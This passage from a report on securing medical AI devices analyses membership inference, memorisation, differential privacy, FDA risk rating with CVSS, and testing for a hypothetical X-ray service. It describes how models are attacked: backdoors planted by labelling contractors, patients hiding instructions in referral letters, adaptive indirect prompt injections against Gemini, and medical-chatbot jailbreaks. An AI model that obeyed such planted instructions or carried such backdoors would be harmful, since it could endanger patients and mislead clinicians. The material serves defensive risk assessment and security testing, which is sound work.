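| Small neural network, long training | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% |

The two classifiers diagnosed about equally well, but the more complex one leaked far more information about patients. A manufacturer can therefore reduce leakage with little loss of diagnostic performance by choosing a simpler final stage or training for less time.

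The last column matters most, because an attacker who confidently identifies a few patients does more harm than one whose guesses about everybody are slightly better than chance. If half of the attacker's candidates were in the training data, a true positive rate of 12.4% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would make more than 99% of the attacker's positive identifications correct. If only one candidate in 100 was in the training data, about 56% of those identifications would be correct.

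Askari and Golnari's attacker was unusually strong. It could compare each classifier with others trained on the same patients, and it used detailed scores for up to 14 findings along with the correct answers. An outsider who queried the X-ray service would have no comparison models and would see only one flag per image. The service's training set is also much larger, so its model probably retains less about each patient. The figures are a better guide to what a well-resourced thief could learn from the weight file than to what an outsider could learn from queries.

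Hiding the scores would not rule out membership inference either. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) showed in *OSLO* that an attacker may need only one query and the label it returns. Their attack works because training images tend to resist adversarial changes better than other images. The attacker uses substitute models to alter an image, sends the altered image to the target model once, and infers that the original was in the training data if the target still labels it correctly. The main results come from a standard set of small photographs, so they don't show how well the attack would work on X-rays.

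Image generators have a more serious problem. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) summarises a study by Dar and colleagues of generators for several kinds of 2D and 3D scan. The generators had memorised more than 37% of patient records, and nearly 70% of the images they generated were copies of a patient's. The rate varies widely. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of artificial brain scans, visual review classed 90% of generated CT scans as replicas of training scans, compared with 10% of generated MR angiograms, which show blood vessels. The X-ray service generates no images, but if its manufacturer made "synthetic" X-rays to share with a partner, assuming they belonged to nobody, it might be handing over copies of real patients' images.

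### Evidence from health records and clinical text

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on coded hospital records that predicts what comes next in a patient's history. They took part of a patient's record from the training data, removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, gave the model the rest, and counted how often it still generated that condition.

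Given only basic demographic facts, the model revealed nothing at the chosen threshold. Given the first 50 codes of a record, it predicted a mental health diagnosis for 202 patients and was correct for 72% of them, but it identified only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis. A membership attack on the same model produced no statistically significant difference between patients in its training data and other patients.

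A model can predict a patient's diagnosis correctly without leaking memorised data. The model predicted HIV for one patient whose record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little more than a history of falls, which is harder to explain by medical reasoning. To distinguish medical inference from memorisation, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and checked whether the model still made the same prediction. They treat a prediction that disappears after a small change in age as a sign of memorisation. The test is imperfect because some conditions depend on age.

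These results suggest that an attacker must already know a lot about a patient. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) therefore rates the risk by the information an attacker must already have and the sensitivity of what the model then reveals. A relative or a hospital employee could obtain the information needed for an attack much more easily than a stranger.

Leakage from a clinical language model looked smaller still. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell which question-and-answer pairs had been used to train Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' records. They used 10,000 pairs from the training data and 10,000 others. The attack had an AUROC of 0.54, and at a 1% false positive rate it identified 1.46% of the training pairs,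 compared with 1% by guessing. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text.

The two studies do not show that only image models are at risk. Askari and Golnari's attack got much of its advantage from comparison models, which Nemecek and colleagues' attacker did not have. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites research showing that simpler attacks can substantially understate leakage. Nemecek and colleagues also tested one question-and-answer pair at a time, whereas *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) found more leakage when the attacker combined all of a patient's records. A manufacturer that fine-tuned its report writer on hospital reports should therefore test for leakage by patient as well as by document.

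Some patients also face a higher risk than averages show. Tonekaboni and colleagues single out patients over 85 and those with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data, because fewer people share their characteristics and any leak is easier to trace to them. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) found a similar problem with photographs of faces, where models were more likely to overfit minority groups, which exposed those groups to attack.

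### Why removing names is not enough

Hospitals normally remove names and other identifiers before they share images for training. This limits the harm from a stolen dataset but doesn't prevent membership inference, because the attacker compares images and doesn't need names in the training data.

A chest X-ray can itself identify a patient. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to judge whether two X-rays came from the same person. It was right 95.55% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.994. Someone with one named X-ray of a patient could use such a model to look for that patient's unnamed images in a leaked dataset, along with any diagnoses attached to them.

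Searching a large archive for a match is harder than judging whether two images match. If the model wrongly matched just 1% of unrelated images, a search through the service's 730,000 images would return about 7,300 false matches. An attacker who also knew the hospital and the month could discard most of them.

Removal can also fail, because some X-rays have the patient's name printed on the film and the software meant to erase it may miss one. *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* describes experiments in which a network memorised a unique feature that appeared in a single training image, and warns that someone with the right method could recover such a name from the model. Recovering a name is less likely with a service that returns only flags than with a model that writes text.

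Askari and Golnari erased the traces of age, sex and race that a simple classifier could detect in the model's internal representation of each image. Membership leakage did not change, although some differences in underdiagnosis between age groups became smaller.

### Leaks from federated training

In federated training, the updates that hospitals send to the central server can reveal their images. The simplest case is one layer of a model that computes z = w·x + b from an image x. If g is the rate at which the loss changes with z, the gradients for the weights and for b are

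∂L/∂wᵢ = g·xᵢ and ∂L/∂b = g

Dividing the weight gradient for pixel i by the bias gradient gives xᵢ, the brightness of that pixel. If a hospital trained on one image and sent these gradients, the server could recover the image exactly without breaching any system.

Recovering images from real updates is harder. A hospital usually trains on many images before it sends an update, so the division gives a blend of them, and deeper networks have no such simple formula. An attacker can still search for images that would have produced a similar update. This search is most likely to succeed with small batches, so a small hospital with few cases needs the most protection.

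Chang and colleagues note that researchers usually treat a cloud provider as "honest but curious": it follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. FDA's draft suggests secure multi-party computation, which lets hospitals train a model together without showing each other their data. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update is meaningless on its own, but the random number cancels out when the server adds them, so the total is correct.

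Secure computation makes poisoning harder to catch because it may hide the individual updates that the server must compare for the median-based defence described earlier. A manufacturer would want to hide the updates if it trusted the hospitals more than its own server, and to see them if the reverse were true.

### Differential privacy

The attacks above can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack cannot show that it doesn't. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one patient's data is in D and missing from D′. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

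P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means that including one patient can barely change the odds of any result. The guarantee may fail by the small amount δ, which developers usually set close to zero.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to say "this patient was in the data". If the patient was, the chance of landing in S is the attacker's true-positive rate. If the patient was not, it is the false-positive rate. So for any attack, however clever,

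true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

| ε | e^ε | Most members an attacker can find at 1% false positives, with δ near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit, because the formula gives far more than 100% |

A developer who advertises differential privacy without giving ε has said very little. A model with ε = 8 may still resist the attacks tried so far, because the noise makes them harder, but the mathematical guarantee adds almost no assurance.

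An assessor can also use the formula to check a claimed ε. Askari and Golnari's leakiest classifier let an attacker identify 12.4% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With δ near zero, ε for that classifier must be at least ln(0.124/0.001), or about 4.8.

Manufacturers also need to say whether the guarantee protects each image or each patient. Patients in Askari and Golnari's two datasets had about three or four images each. If a method protects each image with ε = 1, a patient with three images is protected only with ε = 3, which raises the limit from 2.7% to about 20%.

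Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far any one example can move the weights at each training step and then adding random noise. The protection still holds if the model is extracted or stolen, because nothing an attacker computes from the finished weights can reveal more than the guarantee allows. Differential privacy does not prevent theft, and it does not stop a model from inferring HIV from a patient's blood result if the model would have learned that pattern without that patient's data.

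Differentially private training reduces a model's accuracy, and the loss can be greatest for rare conditions. The model can still learn a common sign because the combined effect of thousands of patients stands out from the noise added during training, but nearly all the evidence for a rare sign comes from the few patients who have it, and the method limits how much each patient can influence the model. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) raises the same concern about under-represented groups of patients, about whom models already learn less.

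Suppose 1% of the X-ray service's true cases, or 146 a year, have an unusual appearance, and private training lowers sensitivity for them from 80% to 40%. The service would miss about 58 more of these patients a year, but its overall sensitivity would drop by only 0.4 percentage points. FDA's draft asks manufacturers that use differential privacy to explain how they handle such trade-offs. Here the explanation should report results for rare presentations separately, because the overall figure would barely show the loss.

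The X-ray model's users see only flags, so a simpler classifier and close protection of the weight file seem a better choice than differential privacy with a small ε. The case for differential privacy is stronger if the manufacturer plans to release the weights or fine-tunes the report writer on real patients' reports.

### Is the model itself personal data?

If a model can reveal facts about patients in its training data, privacy law might apply to its weights as well as the training images. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to single them out.

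Membership inference gives a way to assess whether a model is personal data. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate fits the GDPR's "reasonably likely" standard, and links this measure to guidance from the European Data Protection Board in 2024 and the UK Information Commissioner's Office in 2025. Under this approach, neither training a model on patient data nor removing patients' names is enough to determine whether the model is personal data or anonymous.

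The answer can also depend on who has the model. Askari and Golnari's attack identified some training-set members with high confidence, but it required many comparison models trained on the same patients. An ordinary user of the X-ray service could hardly obtain these, though the manufacturer or a well-equipped thief might. A regulator could reasonably set stricter rules for the weight file than for access to the flags.

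If the weights are personal data, stealing them is a breach of patients' data as well as a commercial loss, and the manufacturer may have to report it. A patient's request for erasure might also extend to the model. Deleting the patient's X-rays from the archive would not remove their influence on the weights, and the surest way to do that is to retrain the model without them. The X-ray service retrains every year, so it could leave those images out of the next version, but the old version would keep running until then and might stay archived for years.

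## Rating the risk

After listing the possible attacks on its product, a manufacturer has to decide which to deal with first and which to tolerate. For accidental failures, safety engineers follow ISO 14971, which defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This method suits the X-ray service's ordinary misses because the manufacturer can count them.

For attacks, FDA asks manufacturers to rate exploitability instead of likelihood. In the agency's view, nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling.

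### Exploitability or probability?

Past failures predict future ones only while their causes stay the same. A detector plate wears out at much the same rate whatever its maker publishes about it, but an attacker may try to exploit a weakness the day after reading about it. The first backdoor in a medical product would have no history, so a manufacturer that relied on past frequencies could put its likelihood at zero.

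One objection is that exploitability is just likelihood under another name. FDA still refers manufacturers to its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) for advice on assessing exploitability, and that guidance uses the phrase "likelihood of exploit". A more serious objection is that exploitability leaves out motive. Two weaknesses can be equally easy to use even if criminals could make millions from one and nothing from the other. Evidence of past attacks helps here. FDA relies on it too, as it wants manufacturers to design out any flaw in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.

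It helps to split the probability into three factors:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(harm, given success)

FDA's argument is strongest for the chance that someone attempts an attack, because that depends on the intentions of unknown people. Testers can estimate how likely a particular set of attacks is to succeed. The chance of harm is a clinical question, which safety engineers would also have to answer for an accidental miss. Rating exploitability means assuming that someone will try an attack, then judging how hard it would be.

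Before a product goes on sale, FDA lets the manufacturer either assume the worst and add matching controls, or justify a lower risk rating that covers the product's whole life. A lower rating is hard to justify because attacks tend to get easier. If a penetration tester, someone hired to attack the product, can exploit a weakness today, FDA expects real attackers to find it easier to exploit over the years.

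### From the security file to the safety file

FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment. Suppose the X-ray service's security team finds that a labelling contractor could make next year's model miss cases from one scanner. This could hurt a patient, so the team passes the finding to the safety engineers. The engineers and clinicians identify the hazard (a delayed reading) and rate how badly it could injure someone. They then combine that severity with the exploitability rating, because they have no probability to use.

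FDA's 2016 guidance provides a matrix for rating risk, with exploitability on one axis and severity of patient harm on the other. Manufacturers use it to decide whether each risk is controlled (acceptable) or uncontrolled. FDA designed the matrix for products already on sale, but the same layout works before release.

According to the National Law Review, the loss of confidential information does not count as patient harm under that guidance. The team would therefore record the theft of model weights only in the security file. But a thief could use the weights to prepare altered X-rays that fool the model, so the team should also raise the exploitability rating for evasion, which does belong in the safety file.

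### Does CVSS fit a weakness that works only sometimes?

Many manufacturers rate exploitability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. Its designers had office computer systems in mind, so a plain CVSS score is a poor guide to what a flaw could do to a patient. Coley and Chase (2019) adapted CVSS for FDA as a series of questions in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*. If an answer suggests that a patient could be hurt, the rubric includes a flag for the analyst to consider a hazard analysis.

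In version 3 of CVSS, the exploitability part of the score is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where AV reflects how close the attacker must get, AC how complex the attack is, PR what privileges it needs and UI whether another person has to do something. AC has only two values, 0.77 for low complexity and 0.44 for high. For a remote attack that needs no privileges and no help, E is 3.89 or 2.22. If the attack seriously damages integrity and nothing else, the full score is 7.5 ("high") or 5.9 ("medium").

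Coley and Chase call attack complexity low if the attacker can expect reliable success or can keep trying with little effort. They call it high if the attacker must repeat steps that each have a low or unpredictable chance of working. A prompt injection that succeeds 15% of the time fits both descriptions, so one competent analyst could score it 7.5 and another 5.9. The better score depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. A hospital user can try repeatedly, but a job applicant with a doctored referral letter may get only one attempt.

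The score can also hide an improvement, because complexity has only two values. Defences on the chatbot described earlier cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%, but an analyst could reasonably rate complexity as low both before and after. The manufacturer should report the measured success rate next to the score, along with the attacks used and the number of attempts.

CVSS scores are also less consistent than their decimal precision suggests. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* compares the ratings that two US government bodies gave the same medical device flaws. The two bodies agreed on every component of the rating for only about 37% of the flaws. They agreed 95% of the time on whether an attack requires someone other than the attacker to act, but only 66% of the time on the loss of confidentiality.

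The rubric seems to help, though the evidence is thin. Four manufacturers tried it on 14 real or theoretical flaws. In three cases, two teams at the same company scored a flaw independently, and both put it in the same severity category each time. One of those pairs has identical published ratings but different scores, 7.5 and 8.3, so the table must contain an error. FDA approved the rubric only for disclosing flaws in products already on sale. A manufacturer that uses it to rate an AI weakness before launch is going beyond what FDA assessed.

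### A backdoor before and after controls

Suppose the labelling contractor succeeds, and the new model contains a backdoor that cuts sensitivity from 95% to 50% on images from the scanner model that supplies a tenth of the X-rays. Of the 40 true cases a day, 36 come from other scanners and 4 from this one. The service now misses

36 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.50 = 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8 cases a day

instead of 2.0. It flags 36.2 of the 40, so overall sensitivity falls from 95% to 90.5%. If nobody notices until the next yearly retraining, the backdoor will have caused 657 extra misses.

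The attack scores 6.5 under CVSS if its complexity is rated low and the contractor works over the internet, has an ordinary labeller's account and needs nobody's help. An analyst who counted the manufacturer's retraining as an action by another person would score it 5.7.

The manufacturer then adds controls. A second labeller from a different company independently labels every image, and each new model must pass a test for each scanner on images that neither company has seen. Later, the manufacturer also starts checking missed cases for each scanner every month. Suppose its rule is to accept a risk of death or serious injury only if exploitability is low.

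| Controls | What the attacker needs | Exploitability | CVSS score | Extra misses before discovery | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One labeller's account | High | 6.5 | Up to 657 | No |
| Second label and release test | Two labellers who collude, and a backdoor that passes the test | Low | 5.3 | Up to 657 | Yes |
| The same, plus a monthly check | The same | Low | 5.3 | About 54, if the check finds it within 30 days | Yes |

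The CVSS score changes little and stays in the "medium" band. The monthly check prevents more than 90% of the extra misses but does not change the score, because it does not make the attack harder. A manufacturer that chose controls by their effect on the score would have no reason to pay for the check.

Severity is also a matter of judgement. Radiologists still read the missed cases in the ordinary queue, so most of these patients would probably come to no harm. The worst case is death from a collapsed lung. If one delayed patient in 100 suffered a serious injury, 657 extra misses would lead to about seven serious injuries. At one in 1,000, they would probably lead to one at most. Both rates are invented, and the manufacturer would need clinicians to estimate the real one.

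Exploitability alone is not enough to decide whether to adopt a control that harms patients. Suppose that automatically deleting suspicious training images would stop the backdoor but lower sensitivity by one percentage point. The service would then miss 146 more cases every year, whether or not anyone attacked it. The deletion would be worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack in a given year were above 146/657, or about 22%. FDA is right that this chance cannot be estimated reliably, but a manufacturer can still make a rough judgement that it is well below 22% and reject the control.

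### Scoring a health assistant with attack trees

Two case studies by the same researchers show how a team might rate attacks on a product more like the planned report writer. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) consider a hypothetical assistant that answers medical questions, reads patient records and calls on outside tools. They drew an attack tree for an attacker who wants to interfere with care, identified four harmful outcomes, and scored each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. They based each likelihood score on the most plausible route to the outcome.

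| Outcome | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's details affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Prompt injection determines the top two scores, because an attacker needs neither medical knowledge nor special access to try it. That part of the ranking is convincing, but the lower scores are less certain. To trigger an unauthorised procedure, an attacker typically needs both a prompt injection and a weakness in the software that assigns the assistant's tasks. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate attacks on that software 2 or 3, depending on the attacker's inside knowledge. If they had used 2, the product would have been 8, and the unauthorised procedure would have ranked last.

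The researchers also rate insider attacks inconsistently. Their scale reserves a likelihood of 1 for attacks that need insider access or rare conditions, yet they give a 3 to an insider engineer who tampers with the model. If the labelling contractor's backdoor had an impact of 5, it could therefore score 5 or 15, depending on which likelihood is used. The numbers are only ranks, so a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 10. The researchers plan to have clinicians and security specialists check the results, but haven't yet.

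Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, replace the likelihood scale with CVSS exploitability. They give each step in the attack tree the values of a similar published flaw. The easiest step sets the score if the attacker needs only one of several, and the hardest sets it if the attacker needs them all.

To inject a prompt, the attacker must first control what reaches the model. The five ways of doing this score between 2.07 and 3.89, and the stage takes the highest score, 3.89. Delivering the hostile prompt also scores 3.89, as does the whole route. The researchers then recalculated the score with different defences.

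- Protecting only the prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, lowers the score to 2.22.
- Protecting accounts, computers and connections lowers it to 1.62.
- Doing both and requiring human approval leaves it at 1.62.

This shows a team where its defences might duplicate each other. But the researchers set the size of each defence's risk reduction by choosing a CVSS category, not by testing the defence. They treat paraphrasing as a change from low to high complexity, which cuts that step's score by 43%. In Yang and colleagues' test, described earlier, paraphrasing helped far more on one model than on another, but the CVSS score would fall by the same 43% for both.

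Rating an attack by its hardest step also ignores how probabilities combine. If an attack has two independent steps that each work 20% of the time, the whole attack works 4% of the time, but this method rates it no harder than either step alone.

Before defences are applied, many of the attack routes score about 7.5, even though they involve quite different weaknesses. Nagaraja and Bahsi say this is partly because they focused on serious attacks over a network and partly because CVSS lacks categories for some language-model behaviour. They reasonably regard the scores as a tool for comparing defences, but the scores are poor evidence of how dangerous the assistant is.

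Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, argue that any single fixed score is misleading for AI because its behaviour can change with its inputs and after retraining. They add simulations that produce a range of scores. A range shows the uncertainty better than one number, but it still depends on the values the analysts enter.

### How realistic are these attacks?

Chang and colleagues asked 106 US healthcare workers how feasible various attacks would be. Respondents rated cybercriminals the most able to tamper with training data (5.14 on average), followed by cloud AI providers (4.92) and healthcare practitioners (4.78). Patients came last (2.19). Respondents found several scenarios realistic, including cloud providers misusing patient data and outside organisations manipulating an AI's predictions.

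The survey collected opinions from people who mostly do other work. About a quarter of the respondents were nurses, and only one (0.9%) was a healthcare IT administrator. Relatively few reported that AI was used for medical imaging. Respondents gave patients a low rating, 2.40, for altering the data that an AI reads, though a patient can hide a line of text in a referral letter without any technical access. The concern they chose most often was inaccuracy caused by poor data, which can happen without an attacker. The survey is better evidence of what hospital staff will watch for than of what attackers will do.

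Records of real attacks suggest that attackers use more conventional methods. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, analysed 1,214 records from 2017 to 2024 of techniques used by 44 criminal groups, state-backed groups, malicious programs and campaigns that had targeted healthcare. Twelve of the 44 logged in with valid credentials. Of 679 relevant software flaws that attackers had exploited, 188 had links to ransomware. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a US payments company, affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion.

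The trends in this analysis are less reliable than the totals. Rahi and colleagues report that techniques for gaining initial access to a network fell from 9% of the records to zero. Attackers can't have stopped breaking in, so the fall probably reflects how researchers document attacks. The records also come mainly from a catalogue of conventional techniques, which is unlikely to include attacks on models.

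AI-specific incidents in care are much harder to find. Chang and colleagues cite news reports that simple jailbreaks could make a medical AI give harmful advice about prescriptions. These reports are evidence of a weakness, but not that any patient was injured. Rahi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have based threat models for clinical AI mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

On this evidence, a manufacturer could reasonably conclude that backdoors matter far less than ransomware and stolen passwords, which already disrupt care and which criminals have a clear reason to use. A gang that secretly lowered an X-ray model's sensitivity would earn nothing unless it told someone and demanded money.

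The opposing view is that attacks on models could be happening without anyone noticing. Rahi and colleagues point out that the effects of tampering with a diagnostic model could be spread thinly and show up as worse advice instead of a system failure. In the worked example, for instance, the backdoor would take an average hospital from one missed case every 20 days to one every 10 or 11, and staff would have little reason to suspect an attack. Intruders can also stay hidden for a long time. In five documented campaigns, not all against hospitals, they remained active for an average of 517 days, long enough to span at least one of the X-ray service's yearly retrainings.

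So the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a clinical model, though it isn't evidence that anyone has. The problem of motive also remains unresolved.

Capable AI could change the relative risks by making attacks easier. Preparing an adversarial image or choosing which labels to falsify used to take a specialist, but AI coding tools can now do much of that work. Coley and Chase tell analysts to assume that the attacker knows the product completely and has any automated tool that would help, so ratings based on that assumption should stay fairly accurate. Ratings that depend on the attacker's skill will go out of date sooner. For instance, Nagaraja and Bahsi give model tampering a likelihood of only 2 or 3, partly because it is technically difficult. But AI also makes ransomware and password theft easier, so it does not by itself make attacks on models the highest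 risk.

The X-ray manufacturer should secure accounts and fix known flaws first. This protects against the attacks that hospitals actually suffer and closes some routes to the training data and the weights. It would not stop a contractor who mislabels images through a legitimate account, or a patient who hides an instruction in a letter. Both threats deserve separate funding, even though neither has a recorded case. Once the report writer is in use, the hidden instruction is the more urgent of the two, because almost anyone could try it.

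## Testing for vulnerabilities

A risk rating depends on guesses about how hard an attack would be, and testing can replace some of them with measurements. A threat model can start from a design, but a vulnerability assessment examines the product as built.

Suppose the team writes the X-ray service's threat model from diagrams and lists an intruder who enters through the web portal. In the vulnerability assessment, a scanner finds that the portal uses an old code library with a published flaw. In a penetration test, a hired attacker uses that flaw, finds a password for the image store and downloads X-rays from all 40 hospitals. Clinical validation would reveal none of this, because it measures whether the model finds collapsed lungs, which the attack doesn't affect. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also treat threat modelling, vulnerability assessment and penetration testing as separate phases,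 in that order.

In its draft guidance on AI devices, FDA asks manufacturers to set success criteria for clinical validation in advance, justify the sample size and report results by subgroup, including clinical site and equipment. Security testers could usefully do the same, but they need inputs that an attacker would choose rather than the images of ordinary patients that validation should use.

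### Conventional tests

Component scanning compares the components listed in the SBOM with public lists of known flaws. It cannot find unpublished flaws, and it often cannot determine whether the product uses the faulty part of a library. FDA recommends that the SBOM include the minimum details on a US government list, and that the manufacturer also state whether each component's maker still supports it and when support will end. FDA also recommends analysing the finished program files, which can reveal a library missing from the SBOM.

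A scan of the X-ray service would cover the library that runs the model but not the data used to train it, so the manufacturer also needs an inventory of AI components. For each version of the model, the inventory would record a hash of the weights, the datasets, the label suppliers, any pretrained model and the flagging threshold. For the report writer, it would also record the foundation model's version, the system prompt and the retrieval library. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common SBOM formats, have fields for models and datasets.

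A scanner can do little with most entries in the inventory, because poisoned datasets have no public register like those for software flaws. The inventory is more useful after an incident. If a contractor is found to have labelled data dishonestly, for example, it shows which versions of the model were trained on those labels.

Fuzzing means sending a program broken or unexpected input to see whether it crashes, hangs or misbehaves. A fuzzer might send the X-ray service an image file that is cut off halfway or has a header giving its width as a million pixels. A crash is a security problem because an attacker might use the same flaw to stop the service or run code on it. Unlike component scanning, fuzzing can find unpublished flaws, including those in the manufacturer's own code.

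Penetration testers combine weaknesses, as in the portal example, to show how far an attacker could get. Their results depend heavily on their skill, their time and what the manufacturer lets them attack. FDA therefore wants the test report to give the testers' independence and expertise, along with the scope, duration, methods and findings. If outsiders did the testing, the manufacturer should submit their original report. If the manufacturer postpones a fix, it should say when the fix will arrive and whether devices already in use will get it.

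FDA's list of tests also includes checks that each control in the threat model works, and code analysis, which can find passwords that a programmer wrote into the software.

### A well-formed file can still be an attack

In its draft guidance on AI devices, FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their security testing addresses the model's risks, and names fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum. Both can miss an adversarial X-ray, because the altered image is a valid file with the right dimensions and permitted brightness values. The service opens it, and the model runs normally but returns a low score for a collapsed lung. Only someone who knows that the patient has one can tell that the score is wrong.

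A tester could give the fuzzer the correct diagnoses and have it report every case the model misses. The fuzzer would then catch errors caused by random changes to the input. But random noise barely changes a model's score, so the tester needs software that searches for harmful changes.

A penetration test could include that search if its scope covered the model. The draft leaves the scope to the manufacturer, and a tester who specialises in breaking into networks may know little about machine learning. However, a manufacturer with only conventional test results would struggle to explain how those results address evasion or poisoning, both on FDA's list of risks.

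In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), researchers easily generated clinically plausible answers that misled a system for questioning patients. They concluded that current testing protocols would miss such attacks, and called on FDA and the EU to require adversarial robustness explicitly. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act partly meets this request, but it does not yet apply to medical devices.

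### Tests for the learned parts

The FDA asks manufacturers for acceptance criteria but does not set pass marks for attacks on models. The table gives illustrative pass marks for the X-ray service and its planned report writer. A manufacturer would have to justify its own based on the harm each attack could cause.

| Test | Assumed access | Metric | Possible acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
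| Adaptive evasion | Knows the model's design and any input filters, sees only flags, can send 500 queries per image | True cases still flagged after the attack | At least 270 of 300 |
| Backdoor scan | The attacker could alter training data; the tester has the weights but does not know the trigger | Deliberately planted backdoors that the scan finds | All 20, with no unexplained alarm on the model for release |
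| Extraction | One hospital's account and a year of its flags (18,250 answers) | The copy's AUROC | At most 0.02 above a model trained only on public labelled X-rays |
| Membership-inference audit | Has the weights, scores and comparison models | Training patients identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate | At most 1% |
| Red-teaming the report writer | Writes the referral letter, knows the system prompt and defences, has no weights, can practise with 2,000 queries | Letters that corrupt an important statement in the draft, and accuracy on ordinary letters | None of 300 new letters succeeds, and accuracy falls by at most one percentage point |

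### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The most common mistake in testing a defence is to use attacks that were designed without it in mind. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to get around it.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a fixed test can be. The Google DeepMind researchers tried to make the language model Gemini leak private data by hiding instructions in material it would read. They built a set of 1,799 hostile prompts that worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0. The same prompts worked 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks.

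They then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5. In a scenario involving calendar entries, the best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time after 2,160 practice queries. The 18% and 94.6% come from different sets of tasks, so they are not directly comparable. But the same technique had succeeded 100% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario, so the training had hardly helped there. In an email scenario, the training helped considerably, reducing the success rate from 99.8% to 53.6%. Google has since replaced both models, but the lesson about test design still applies.

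An adaptive attack can also fail against a defence that is still vulnerable. Shi and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed versions of three attacks against eight defences, and the adaptive version did worse in eight of the 24 comparisons. They suspect that some defences gave the attacker's search poor feedback without removing the weakness. A manufacturer should therefore run both versions and count the result of whichever does more damage.

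For the X-ray model, testers can use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library of attacks and defences. They should first check that an attack works on an undefended model and becomes more effective as they allow larger changes to the image. If either check fails, the attack is probably set up wrongly, and a pass isn't evidence that the model is robust. They should also vary the kind of change, because, as Pal and colleagues point out, robustness tests mostly use small pixel changes, which may not resemble how real X-rays differ.

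The criterion in the table applies to an attacker who doesn't have the model's weights. Finlayson and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a model that detects collapsed lungs to zero when they had its weights, so any ordinary model would probably fail a criterion set for that level of access. The manufacturer should still test the model against an attacker who has the weights, and use the result to decide how carefully to guard the weight file.

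### Scanning for backdoors

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes two main ways to scan a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would make the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

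In the X-ray service, trigger inversion would look for a small mark that makes the model report diseased patients as clear. It could easily miss a backdoor triggered by the overall look of one scanner's images. Testing the method only on the kind of trigger it was built to find would hide this weakness. The manufacturer should have one team plant varied backdoors in copies of the model and another team use the method to look for them. If the second team found all 20 of 20 planted backdoors, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the method misses fewer than about 14% of backdoors like those.

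A scan that works on one type of AI often fails on another, so good results on photographs or text are weak evidence that it will work on X-rays. Scans can also find "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learned without anyone planting them. For instance, an X-ray model might associate one hospital's film marker with healthy lungs. The tester may be unable to tell whether someone planted the shortcut, but an attacker could exploit it either way, so the manufacturer should fix it.

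The TrojAI report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. The manufacturer should not claim that the report writer's foundation model is free of backdoors because a scan found none.

### Measuring theft and leakage

Public datasets already include labelled chest X-rays, so a thief could train a reasonable model without querying the service. An extraction test should therefore measure how much better a copy performs when it is trained with the service's answers than with public data alone. Simple agreement between the copy and the original is a poor metric because the service leaves most images unflagged, so a copy that flags nothing would still agree with it on most images.

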